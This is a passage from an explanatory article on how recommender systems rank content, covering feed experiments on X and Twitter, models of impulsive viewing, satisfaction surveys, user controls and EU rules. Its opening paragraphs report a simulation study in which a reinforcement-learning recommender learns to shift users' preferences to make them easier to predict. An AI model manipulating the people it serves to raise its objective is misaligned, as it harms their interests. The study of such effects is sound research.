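The improvement on the last two rows is expected, because the penalty trains the recommender to raise those values. Carroll and colleagues call the loss of engagement slight, but engagement under the long-run recommender fell by 30%, which few companies would accept.

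A real platform cannot look up its users' preferences, so the researchers also trained a neural network to infer them from 7,500 simulated histories of what users had seen and chosen. When they trained the recommenders on this network's predictions, the penalty still worked and reduced engagement by about 14%. The network underestimated the harm. For the long-run recommender without a penalty, it estimated the sum of the three values at 7.17, when the true figure was 3.36. It still ranked the penalised recommender above the unpenalised one, so its estimates were good enough to choose between them.

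The "natural" standard is debatable because random recommendations influence people too, and in this simulation they moved users in the opposite direction from the trained recommenders. Judging by initial preferences also has a drawback, since it penalises a recommender for helping someone discover a new interest. Carroll and colleagues present both standards as cautious reference points and say that a system should not try to keep preferences static.

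The simulation's designers acknowledge that they built it so that a long-run recommender would gain from changing users. It shows that this incentive can exist and that reinforcement learning can find it. Because all the simulated users started with similar preferences, it cannot show whether people with different tastes would converge.

No one has shown that a deployed recommender shifts its users' tastes to make them easier to predict. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice. The question has practical relevance because YouTube and Meta have both worked on reinforcement learning for recommendation. Answering it would take an experiment that randomly assigns users to recommenders trained for the short run or the long run, then tests whether the long-run group has become more predictable and stays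 so when both groups get the same feed.

### Lasting effects on X

The best recent evidence on persistence concerns political attitudes, which are not the same as tastes in music or film. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment run in the summer of 2023 without X's cooperation. The researchers randomly assigned active users in the United States to either X's algorithmic feed or a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed, and paid them to use it for about seven weeks. The final survey was completed by 4,965 people.

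Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed and 24% used the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on separately from the effect of switching it off.

| Share of participants who | Stayed chronological | Switched algorithm on | Stayed algorithmic | Switched algorithm off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held an unfavourable view of Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
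| Considered the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Switching the algorithm on raised all three figures, while switching it off hardly changed them. Switching it on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on an index of all the questions about policy and current events. That shift is small and appears to have come mainly from Republicans and independents. Neither switch detectably changed which party people identified with or how warmly they felt towards each side.

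Gauthier and colleagues conclude that first exposure to the algorithm has lasting effects. If the algorithm had already changed long-term users' views, and those changes persisted, switching it off for seven weeks would do little. This could also explain an earlier result from Facebook and Instagram, where replacing the algorithmic feed with a chronological one during the 2020 US election had no detectable effect on attitudes.

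The researchers did not observe whether people who had switched the algorithm on kept their new views after switching it off again, because participants were paid to stay on their assigned feed until they had completed the final survey. They inferred that the views persist by comparing people who had chosen different feeds before the study began. The results held up when the researchers adjusted for age, education and other recorded characteristics, but they acknowledge that the two groups may differ in unrecorded ways, such as a desire for control.

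The accounts people follow are a plausible mechanism. The algorithm showed users more posts by conservative activists, and some users began to follow them. Users keep following an account until they remove it, and the accounts they follow determine what appears in their chronological feed. After seven weeks with the algorithm on, the share of posts from conservative accounts in people's chronological feeds was 9 percentage points, or 60%, higher than for people who had never switched. Anyone who then turned the algorithm off would still have received those posts.

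That mechanism makes lasting exposure more likely, but it weakens the case for a lasting change in what people want. Someone's views might stay the same after the algorithm is turned off only because the accounts it led them to still supply the same content. An experiment could separate these explanations by also removing the follows users added while the algorithm was on, then recording whether they sought those accounts out again. Some evidence suggests that continuing exposure matters. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which people who deactivated Facebook, and so lost both the algorithm and the accounts they followed, became less politically polarised.

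## Why can a high score miss what users value?

A recommender can serve people badly without changing their tastes. It may predict their behaviour wrongly, for example by predicting a click when the user scrolls past. Or it may predict correctly, but the behaviour is a poor guide to what they value. Collecting more of the same data fixes only the wrong predictions, and it can make the outcome worse for users.

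Suppose a service ranks a gossip clip and a lecture by their estimated click rates.

| | Early estimate of click rate | True click rate | Viewers who are glad they watched | Glad viewers per 100 showings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gossip clip | 20% | 30% | 20% | 6 |
| Lecture | 25% | 12% | 75% | 9 |

The early estimates put the lecture first by mistake. After thousands more showings, the estimates are right and the gossip clip moves to the top, but the number of glad viewers per 100 showings has fallen from 9 to 6. Another million clicks would not reverse this, because a click looks the same whether or not the viewer regrets it. The service needs a different kind of data, such as viewers' own answers. In economics, a revealed preference is what a person's behaviour suggests they want, and a stated preference is what they say they want.

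### An impulsive self and a reflective self

A party guest who empties a bowl of crisps may not want the host to refill it. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses this example to introduce a model of people who do things they don't want to do.

In the model, a user sees items one after another, and an impulsive self and a reflective self share the decision to continue. Each item appeals to the impulsive self with probability p, which the researchers call the content's "moreishness". If it does, the user automatically moves on to the next item. Otherwise the reflective self decides. The reflective self gets an average value v from each item while its interest lasts, and after each item that interest continues with probability q. For every item, the user also gives up W, the value of whatever else they could be doing.

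A session therefore has two parts. While the reflective self is interested, the user gains v − W per item, for 1/(1 − q) items on average. After that the user gains nothing and loses W per item, but continues for as long as the impulsive self does, which is another p/(1 − p) items on average. Adding the parts gives:

length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, and stays away if it expects negative welfare. The table shows the results for v = 3 and W = 1.

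| Feed | p | q | Average session length | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.5 | 2 items | 4 |
| More moreish | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 items | 3 |
| Very moreish | 0.75 | 0.5 | 5 items | 1 |
| At the limit | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 items | 0 |
| Holds reflective interest for longer | 0 | 0.8 | 5 items | 10 |

Two of these feeds produce sessions of five items, but one gives the user a welfare of 1 and the other gives 10, so a platform cannot distinguish them by session length alone.

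As the platform raises p, sessions lengthen until p reaches 0.8. Just beyond that, the user quits, and the average length drops from six items to none. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, the longest sessions occur where welfare reaches zero.

Content that is hard to put down may also be more enjoyable, so moreishness is not always bad for users. If the value of each item, v, rises with its moreishness, p, so that v = 3 + p, welfare peaks at about 4.2 when p is 0.29. A platform that maximised session length would raise p to 0.85, where sessions last nearly eight items and welfare falls to zero.

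Longer sessions can also leave users worse off when the impulsive self has no influence. A series of instructional videos may hold someone's interest for longer than one short video that answers the question, but give less value per item. With q = 0.8 and v = 1.6, the user watches five items and gets a welfare of 3, compared with two items and a welfare of 4 at the starting point.

Kleinberg and colleagues show that maximising engagement brings users close to the highest possible welfare if no content is very moreish and all content has roughly equal value. It is hard to tell whether a platform's content meets those conditions, so they suggest asking users how long they meant to stay. In the very moreish feed, for example, people would want two items but consume five.

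The platform in this model aims only to make its users happy, so the harm comes from misreading their behaviour, not from the pursuit of profit. However, the model is theoretical and does not show how moreish any real feed is. It also treats the reflective self's judgement as what the user really wants. This is debatable, because someone who calls an evening of sitcoms a waste may be saying what they think they should.

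### Why recommending only worthy items also fails

If clicks mislead, a platform might try to recommend whatever would do the user most good. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) uses one author's experience to explain why this can fail. The author's first DVD order from Netflix was *Lawrence of Arabia*, which runs for nearly four hours. The author returned it unwatched four months later and finally saw the film on a 15-hour flight, where there was little else to do.

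In their model, each item has an enrichment u, its lasting value to the user, and a temptation t, its immediate appeal. The user picks the option with the highest λu + (1 − λ)t, where λ is the weight they put on enrichment. The options include something outside the platform. In this example, λ is 0.4.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 10 | 2 | 5.2 |
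| Comedy clip | 4 | 8 | 6.4 |
| Outside the platform: scrolling another app | 1 | 9 | 5.8 |
| Outside the platform: studying for an exam | 12 | 1 | 5.4 |

If the alternative is another app, recommending the documentary sends the user to that app, for an enrichment of 1, while recommending the clip keeps them on the platform, for an enrichment of 4. If the alternative is studying, recommending the clip lowers the user's enrichment by 8 points, so the best recommendation is one they will ignore. Showing the clip and the documentary together doesn't help, because the user always picks the clip.

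Anwar and colleagues prove that the best strategy is to recommend, in each round, the item with the highest expected enrichment, accounting for what the user is likely to choose. The proof assumes the platform knows every item's enrichment and temptation, and what alternatives each user tends to have. To estimate these from real data, they assume people weigh enrichment more heavily when rating an item than when choosing it. Their method beat recommenders that ignored temptation in simulations and on MovieLens data. They say the model fits services such as YouTube and Netflix, where people choose what to watch, better than social feeds, where seeing a post is almost the same as consuming it.

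### What Twitter's users said they wanted

The most direct evidence on social feeds comes from a February 2023 audit of Twitter, reported in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 806 users in the United States. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets from each person's engagement-ranked timeline, hiding them during collection. The researchers also retrieved the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

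The table shows how the engagement-based tweets differed from the chronological ones, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
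| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Across all tweets, people slightly preferred the algorithm's selection, so engagement partly reflected what they wanted. For political tweets, they preferred the chronological selection. Twitter's own experiments had shown that the algorithm made people spend more time on the service, so it succeeded by the standard of revealed preference.

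Milli and colleagues then tried ranking by stated preference. They took the roughly 20 tweets each person had judged and kept the ten that person most wanted to see. This selection was less angry, partisan and hostile than the engagement-based one, and it made readers happier.

Ranking tweets by what people said they wanted made the feed less partisan, but almost entirely by dropping tweets from the other political side. Hostility fell mainly because readers saw fewer attacks on their own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. This kind of ranking could therefore narrow the range of political views people see. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply without the feed becoming more one-sided.

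A pool of 20 tweets offers little choice, and engagement ranking had picked about half of them. People might welcome polite tweets from their opponents if the pool contained more of them. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and the audit captured their feeds at a single point in time.

A newer audit, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), helps explain why engagement and stated values diverge. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues collected the feeds of 715 American users in September and October 2024. They used a language model to label the values each post expressed, such as caring or tradition. They then compared these with the values each user said they held, using a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1.

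Posts by the accounts people followed matched their values fairly well (0.30), but the ones X's algorithm was more likely to promote conflicted slightly with those values (−0.15). The conflict was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the figure for Republicans was slightly positive.

Users tended to like and repost posts that matched their values. The posts they replied to matched much less well, and for Democrats the relationship was slightly negative (−0.07), probably because people often reply to argue. X's score gave a predicted reply 27 times the weight of a predicted like in the 2023 code and 10 times in August 2026. A model could predict these replies perfectly and still fill someone's feed with posts they object to. Epstein and colleagues had only 961 engagement events from 149 people, and they say an experiment still has to test whether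 replies cause the mismatch.

People may enjoy a feed just as much when it shows them fewer divisive posts. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) describes an experiment that compared an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed and one that reduced the influence of extreme and very frequent posters. The third feed cut exposure to toxic content without reducing enjoyment. "Diversifying" here means giving those posters less influence, which is different from widening the range of subjects each person sees.

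### How correct scores produce a one-note list

The gap between engagement and value can make a feed less varied. Kleinberg and colleagues show that a feed mixed from several sources behaves like the weighted average of those sources. Suppose a platform has two kinds of content, clips that match the very moreish feed in the earlier table and talks that match the starting point. An equal mix has p = 0.375, which gives sessions of 2.6 items and a welfare of 3.4. A platform that maximises session length would show only clips, which gives sessions of 5 items and a welfare of 1.

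In that example, though, the feed with the highest welfare contains only talks. Variety adds nothing to welfare in the model or to a sum of item scores, so a platform that measured the value of every item perfectly could still produce a monotonous list.

Suppose a user watches one thing each evening, and wants a comedy on 70% of evenings and a documentary on the other 30%. The service can't tell which kind of evening it is, so it correctly scores each comedy 0.7 and each documentary 0.3.

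| List of ten | Sum of scores | Evenings with something the user wants |
|---|---|---|
| Ten comedies | 7.0 | 70% |
| Nine comedies and one documentary | 6.6 | 100% |
| Five of each | 5.0 | 100% |

Ranking by score produces ten comedies. Replacing one with a documentary lowers the total score but gives the user something to watch every evening, including evenings when they want a documentary. The user loses almost nothing, because nine comedies remain for the evenings when they want one.

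Repetition causes a similar problem when people consume several items in a row. Suppose the first comedy is worth 10 and the first documentary 6, and each further item of the same kind is worth half as much as the one before. Four comedies are worth 10 + 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 = 18.75, while two of each are worth 15 + 9 = 24. A system that scores each item separately would still rank every comedy above every documentary.

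Picking the items with the highest total score gives the best list only if the value of each item doesn't depend on the others. This may be roughly true for someone comparing ten recipes for the same dish. It is less likely to be true for someone choosing an evening's viewing, which is why X and other services adjust the list for variety after scoring.

The same arithmetic can lead users with different tastes to the same kind of item. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) studies a platform that shows each user two items, each either popular or niche, and the user takes the one they value more. In a simplified version, a popular item is worth 4 to everyone, while a niche item is worth 10 to a fifth of users and 1 to the rest. The niche item's average value is 2.8, so a platform that has not yet identified who likes it fills both places with popular items, and every user gets a value of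 4.

If the platform offers one of each, a fifth of users get 10 and the others still get 4, for an average of 5.2. Each user consumes one item either way, so click counts would be the same for both lists. The mixed list also helps the platform explore, since it can reveal who prefers niche items.

Judging items by the immediate response also undervalues unfamiliar ones. Suppose a user plays a familiar song 60% of the time it appears and a song by an unknown artist 30% of the time. If one in three of those first plays leads to ten more plays of the artist later, the unknown song produces an average of 0.3 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.3 plays each time it appears, but a model that predicts only the next play ranks it below the familiar one.

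### Adding users' answers to the score

Platforms know that clicks and watch time are imperfect guides. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) reports on a workshop of 18 experts that covered seven major platforms. As Milli and colleagues summarise its conclusions, many platforms ask users about individual items, train models to predict the answers, and include those predictions in their rankings. Each predicted answer becomes another term in the weighted sum. The experts agreed that using these predictions can improve retention, meaning how many users keep coming back.

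Survey answers are very scarce. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the Chinese company Kuaishou that asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" on about 0.5% of views. Fewer than 2% of those questions get a response, so there is less than one answer per 10,000 views. If the answers and the behavioural data trained the same parts of a model in the same way, the behavioural data would overwhelm the answers.

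The researchers therefore added a small, separate set of parameters that clicks and watch time cannot alter. These parameters learn from the answers to rank videos that satisfied users above videos that did not. An extra training objective then pushes the main model's ranking towards that order.

In a seven-day test in two parts of the service, the share of satisfied answers rose by 0.9% and 0.5%, and dissatisfied answers fell by 0.7% and 1.1%. Watch time rose by about half a percent. Users see the question only after watching at least seven seconds or half of a video, so the answers exclude videos that people skip at once.

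Meta reported larger effects in *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026). The company asks randomly chosen viewers to rate from 1 to 5 how well a video matches their interests. When its earlier rules for inferring interest marked a video as a match, viewers agreed only 48.3% of the time. A model trained on the survey answers raised this to 63.2%, so more than a third of its matches were still wrong.

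Meta then used the model's predictions to raise or lower videos in the ranking and tested the change on more than 10 million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.8% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Meta says the system now delivers more niche videos and fewer generic popular ones. That would work against convergence, but the company gives no figures for how much users' feeds overlap or how varied each one is. It also lists more diverse recommendations as future work.

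In both companies' tests, satisfaction and engagement rose together, so the results do not show which one a platform would give up if it had to choose. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a short-video platform with over 400 million daily users that measures its success mainly by engagement and earns commissions on virtual gifts and on products sold through videos.

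Surveys about single videos also don't measure repetition across a feed. A viewer can honestly say that each of ten similar clips matched their interests and still wish the feed had included something else.

### Inferring value from return visits

Platforms can also look at whether people come back. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a user's impulsive self can prolong a session, but only the reflective self decides to start one, so visits are better evidence of value than session length. Anwar and colleagues describe a recommender by Agarwal and colleagues that uses the probability of return as a sign of long-term satisfaction.

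Return visits are still an incomplete measure of welfare. In the earlier table, raising p from 0 to 0.75 cuts welfare from 4 to 1, but the user keeps visiting because welfare remains above zero. A platform would notice the loss sooner if the user's alternatives varied from day to day, since the user would then choose them over a less valuable feed more often. Habit or a notification might also bring people back without much reflection, which the model leaves out.

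*Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) models a user who interacts more often when recommendations are good enough and gradually leaves when they are not. Long stretches of consumption also wear out the user's interest. So a platform that wants people to keep returning may do better to suggest a break than to recommend another item.

It is hard to know which recommendation led a user to return. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025), a study at Pinterest, a site where people collect images and ideas, points out that someone may come back for a different purpose. Its system therefore ranks items by the predicted chance that the user will save them and later return to them.

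*Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a survey at Meta, which collected 63,708 answers about how likely people were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. Adding a person's answer to a model that predicted whether they would come back the next day raised its accuracy from 78% to 83%. Answers from separate groups about whether a video matched their interests or was worth their time did not significantly improve the predictions. What brings people back evidently differs from what they consider worth their time, so a platform that optimises for return visits may still neglect the latter.

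The researchers trained a model to predict the answers, then raised the scores of videos that people seemed likely to return for and lowered the scores of the rest. In a 14-day test, presses of "not interested" fell by 2.6%, while sessions per user rose by only 0.03%. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that the test does not establish any longer-term benefit, and that their question covers one video, not a whole session.

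*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) comes closer to measuring the value of variety. The researchers examined which behaviours precede a lasting rise in activity among light users of a service. Only about 4% of these users made that change. After the researchers accounted for how many items each person had seen, several shallow forms of engagement switched from predicting a rise to predicting the opposite. Saving items and engaging deeply with diverse content still predicted a rise.

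If varied engagement causes people to return, a platform that rewards it would have a commercial reason to broaden what each person sees. But the finding is only a correlation, as is the link between diverse listening and loyalty at Spotify.

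## What can users control, and how does it enter the ranking?

A platform that relies on surveys or return visits still has to infer what its users value. User controls let people state it directly. How much a control changes their feed depends on which part of the recommender it acts on and how much that part affects the final ranking.

### Five things a control can change

| What the control changes | Examples | Effect on the ranking |
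|---|---|---|
| The data | Deleting a watch history, resetting recommendations | The model has fewer past responses from which to estimate the user's tastes |
| The inferred profile | Removing "horror" from a list of interests | Items on that topic match the user less well |
| The score | Giving predicted engagement less weight | The same predictions add up to a different total |
| The candidates | Muting an account, filtering out a word | Matching items never appear, however high they would have scored |
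| The whole algorithm | Switching to a chronological feed or another developer's feed | A different rule selects and orders the items |

Deleting data has limits. A reset clears the history behind the user's own vector but leaves the item vectors alone, because the model learns those from everybody's behaviour. So a reset can remove a wrong guess about one person, but it cannot remove the popularity bias in the item vectors. Someone who has just reset their recommendations may even see much the same items as other newcomers, since the system knows little about any of them. On Instagram, the reset leaves followed accounts in place unless the user chooses to unfollow them, and personalisation resumes with the user's next interactions, according to Trattner (2026), in *You’ve Changed. Shouldn’t Your Algorithm?*

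A user's vector has no "horror" entry to set to zero, so a platform that lets users edit their profiles needs a separate list of interests in words and a rule for how that list affects scores. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls* that Facebook generates such a list from each person's activity in the app.

Muting an account and pressing "not interested" can affect the ranking in different ways. X removes posts by muted accounts before it scores anything. A press of "not interested" gives the model one more example of what the user dislikes. For each later post, the model predicts the chance that the user will press "not interested", and X's August 2026 code multiplies that chance by −43.2. If an earlier press raises the predicted chance for a similar post from 0.1% to 1%, the post loses 43.2 × 0.009 = 0.39 points, as much as it would lose if its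 chance of a like fell by 78 percentage points. If the prediction hardly changes, the post stays about where it was in the ranking.

A single button can also affect ranking in more than one way. Facebook introduced "Show more" and "Show less" buttons in October 2022. Pressing "Show more" temporarily raised the ranking score of that post and others like it, as 9to5Mac reported. The presses also served as training data for a model that predicts people's preferences. Meta (2022) explained that the buttons would produce far fewer examples than the billions generated by likes and other interactions, so its engineers had to train the model on limited data. Meta has since renamed the buttons "Interested" and "Not interested", according to a 2025 update to its *New Ways to Customize Your Facebook Feed* (2022).

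Meta's *User Control* lists the company's current settings, which include both soft and hard controls. Hiding a post trains the system to deliver fewer posts like it, but the system determines what counts as similar. A separate filter hides posts containing words or emojis the user has chosen, which is more predictable but cruder. Someone who filters out "shooting" to avoid crime news may also lose posts about basketball and photography.

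### The arithmetic of a slider

Few commercial services publish enough detail to show how much a user's setting affects the ranking, but Liu, Shivaram and colleagues (2024) do so in *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?* for a research system they built. Their recommender for American political news has two sliders for each of 11 topics, such as taxes and immigration. One sets how much of the topic the reader wants, and the other sets the political stance of the articles, from −2 (extreme liberal) to +2 (extreme conservative).

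The score of an article is

s = λ s_r + (1 − λ)(topic match + stance match)/2

Here s_r is the predicted probability that the reader will up-vote the article. A model estimates it from the article's words and retrains after every up-vote or down-vote. The two matches compare the article with the reader's profile of interests and stances. The constant λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the prediction counts relative to the profile.

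Suppose article X resembles what the reader has up-voted before but fits their slider settings badly, while article Y fits the settings well.

| | s_r | Topic match | Stance match | Score at λ = 0.4 | Score at λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article X | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| Article Y | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.53 |

With the same slider settings, Y ranks first at λ = 0.4, as the reader asked, but X ranks first by a wide margin at λ = 0.9. The order flips at λ = 0.6.

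The value of λ also limits the effect of any slider. If a reader moves the sliders until both of an article's matches rise from 0.2 to 0.8, the article gains 0.36 points at λ = 0.4 but only 0.06 at λ = 0.9. At λ = 0.9, the reader might notice no difference even though the profile had updated.

Liu and colleagues fixed λ at 0.4 after preliminary tests. Readers could not change it, but they could alter their profile using sliders. Each slider shows the current make-up of the 200 top-ranked articles, such as their average stance on taxes. When a reader moves a slider, the software searches for profile values that would produce the requested mix, re-ranking the articles after each attempt. Choosing a mix is easier to understand than setting a weight, and the search can partly make up for a large λ by changing the profile more. But because a match cannot exceed 1, some mixes may remain out of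 reach.

The system calculates matches with cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. Take a reader with interests of 1 in taxes and 4 in healthcare. An article about taxes alone has a topic match of 1/√17, or 0.24. If the reader swaps the two interests, the match rises to 0.97. If they set both to 1 or both to 4, it is 0.71. Raising every interest by the same factor has no effect, since one topic can gain only if others lose.

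The published formula compares the direction of stance vectors and ignores their length, so an article about taxes with a stance of +1 gets the same stance match as one with a stance of +2. Only s_r can separate the moderate article from the extreme one, so a reader who asks for more moderate coverage from the same political side depends on a part of the score that the sliders do not directly control.

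### What the platforms offer

The most common new control on the large platforms is an editable list of topics. Instagram introduced one, called Your Algorithm, for its short videos (Reels) in December 2025. Users can add or remove topics, or tap a topic to see examples of the videos it covers, as Social Media Today reported when the tool reached everyone in the United States. Instagram extended it to the main feed in June 2026 (Hutchinson, *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed*, 2026).

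TikTok's Manage Topics lets users adjust how much they see of a subject, and separate filters work on keywords. Trattner points out that, according to TikTok, the topic setting does not remove a subject entirely.

Written requests have spread during 2026. In February, Threads, Meta's text-based network, introduced Dear Algo, which lets users make requests in public posts, such as one that begins "Dear Algo" and asks for more about podcasts. On 16 June it added Your Algo (Ammon News, *Social media’s next evolution*, 2026). This version is private, and users choose whether a request lasts one, three or seven days (Сизов, *Наступний крок еволюції соціальних мереж*, 2026).

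Facebook's version of Your Algorithm followed on 13 October. It covers the main feed and Reels, and people can add or remove interests through a chatbot prompt, as Hutchinson reported in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (2026). After pressing "Interested" or "Not interested" on a post, they may also get follow-up questions, which they can answer in their own words. Meta says recommendations can change within the same session.

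When someone adds an interest, Facebook gives the topic extra weight for a limited period, according to Hutchinson's account of a post by Meta's engineers. This works like exploration, since a new interest has no engagement record yet. Once the period ends, the system weighs the topic against everything else it has learnt about that person.

These tools also serve the companies' interests. Ammon News notes that customisable feeds are a way to boost engagement, because people spend more time with content they have asked for. A company that wants more engagement has good reason to help users describe what they like, but less reason to help them spend less time on the service or to let them switch off ranking by predicted engagement altogether.

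Bluesky, a smaller social network, gives users more freedom by letting outside developers supply whole feeds. A developer's server chooses and orders the posts, and the Bluesky app displays them. Users can switch between these feeds without changing the accounts they follow or leaving the network.

One of them is MySky, which Jonathan Stray of the University of California, Berkeley, and Renée DiResta of Georgetown University presented in September 2026. It had more than 60,000 daily users by then, according to DiResta and Kramer (2026), in *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand*. Its settings panel follows the stages of an ordinary recommender:

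- **Sources.** Users decide how much of the pool comes from accounts they follow, posts those accounts liked, authors and topics they have liked themselves, and posts popular across the network. In one example the shares are 30%, 20%, 25% and 25%. Raising one lowers the others. Another slider sets how far back the feed looks.
- **Ranking.** Users set how much it matters that a post is engaging, meaning that they are likely to like, share or comment on it, and how much it matters that it is constructive. There is also a slider for politics.
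- **Diversification.** The last stage has penalties for repeated authors and repeated topics.

The ranking sliders let users make a choice that Liu and colleagues made themselves when they fixed λ. Suppose MySky adds a post's engagement and constructiveness scores with equal weights of 0.5. A provocative post that scores 0.9 for engagement and 0.2 for constructiveness gets 0.55, and a thoughtful one that scores 0.4 and 0.8 gets 0.60. If the user changes the weights to 0.75 for engagement and 0.25 for constructiveness, the provocative post gets 0.73 and the thoughtful one gets 0.50.

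MySky's settings also affect homogenisation more directly than a list of topics does. The penalties for repetition counteract narrowing within a feed. The share of popular posts affects convergence, because someone who raises it will probably see more of what everyone else sees.

### From a written request to a ranking

Facebook uses large language models to interpret what people write, and combines the result with existing signals such as viewing and engagement. *Facebook's Your Algorithm* (2026), Postoria's guide for marketers, notes that Meta's announcement gives no formula for how much the written preferences count. The general steps are still fairly clear, because a sentence must be converted into numbers or rules before the ranking system can use it.

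Trattner gives the example of a request to keep a local newspaper but see fewer disaster videos. The language model first has to split this request into two parts: no change to a source (the newspaper), and less of a subject (disasters) in a particular format (video).

The system then has to find the videos the request covers. It might use topic labels that another model has attached to each video, or convert the request and the videos into vectors and measure how close they are. Both methods give each video a match score m, say 0.9 for footage of a flood and 0 for a gardening tip.

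Finally, the match has to affect the order. A simple way is to add a term to the existing score:

new score = S + b·m

Here S is the score before the request and b is the strength of the instruction, which is negative for "less". If the flood video starts at 0.80 and the gardening tip at 0.60, a strength of −0.1 lowers the flood video to 0.71, so it stays first. A strength of −0.3 lowers it to 0.53, which puts it below the gardening tip. In both cases the user writes the same sentence and the language model interprets it correctly. As with λ, the platform chooses b, and that choice determines whether the request changes the order.

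A request for more of something has to reach the retrieval stage as well as the ranker. The ranker can lower any post it receives, but it can only raise posts that retrieval has already found. If a user asks for more pottery and the pool of 2,000 candidates contains two pottery posts, no value of b will put a third in the feed. One way to find more is to add a search for pottery to the usual retrieval sources.

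Misunderstandings can occur at every step. A local newspaper's video about a flood falls under both parts of the request, and the user may not know which part took precedence. Trattner argues that the interface should show how the system has interpreted a request and let the user correct it. Instagram partly does this for single topics by showing example videos.

### What users still cannot ask for

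Some controls are simply missing. When Instagram brought Your Algorithm to its main feed, users could not ask it for more posts from the accounts they follow (Bell, 2026, *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*). According to Hutchinson (2026, *Instagram tests more algorithm controls*), further tests later that month still left out some of users' biggest requests.

Users can make other requests only vaguely. Trattner notes that showing a topic less often, pausing it for a month and excluding it until further notice are different requests, but a "show less" button doesn't let users specify which one they mean. Threads comes closest to letting users set a duration, but its longest option is a week.

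Users also have little say over what replaces the topics they remove. Suppose someone's feed is 40% football, 30% cooking, 20% history and 10% music, which gives an entropy of 1.85 bits, and they remove football. If the system fills the gap with more of the other three in the same proportions, entropy drops to 1.46 bits, so the user's correction has narrowed the feed. If it fills the gap with four new topics at 10% each, entropy rises to 2.65 bits. If those new topics consist of the posts most popular with everyone, the feed becomes more varied but also more like other people's. Trattner wants platforms to tell users which of these will happen and offer them a choice.

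Topic lists give users no natural way to ask for variety. A system can act on "more cooking" by raising the scores of individual cooking posts, but "a better mix" describes the whole feed, so the system would have to change the step that comes after scoring, as MySky's penalties do. People can also add only the interests they can name, so a topic list is of limited help in finding a kind of music they have never heard of.

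### What EU law requires

Two articles of the Digital Services Act, the European Union's main law on online platforms, deal with control over recommenders. Article 27 requires platforms to explain, in plain language in their terms and conditions, the main parameters of their recommender systems and any options users have to influence them. They must give the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. A social network that ranks posts largely by predicted replies would have to say so and explain why, but the article does not mention numerical weights.

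If a platform offers several ways of ordering content, Article 27 also requires it to let users choose one and change their choice at any time. The setting must be easy to reach from the part of the service where the ordering applies, so a chronological option several menus deep would not comply. But Article 27 does not require a platform to create new options.

Article 38 requires only very large platforms and search engines to offer, for each of their recommender systems, at least one option that does not rely on profiling. These are services that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, including their interests and behaviour. A designated service with one recommender for its main feed and another for short videos therefore needs such an option for each.

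Turning off profiling does not guarantee more variety. A list of the most popular posts would satisfy Article 38 but show everyone the same items. A chronological feed, the more familiar alternative, differs between people as much as the accounts they follow do. It can also preserve some of the algorithm's earlier influence, as in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X, where people had started following accounts the algorithm showed them.

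Article 38 also limits users to accepting or refusing profiling as a whole. Neither article gives them a right to correct one mistaken interest and keep the rest of their profile. Trattner notes that the two articles do not create a general requirement for a full reset either.

The Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors go further, recommending complete and permanent resets, along with feedback that has swift, direct and lasting effects. The guidelines are voluntary, but the Commission considers them when it assesses whether platforms meet their legal duties to protect minors.

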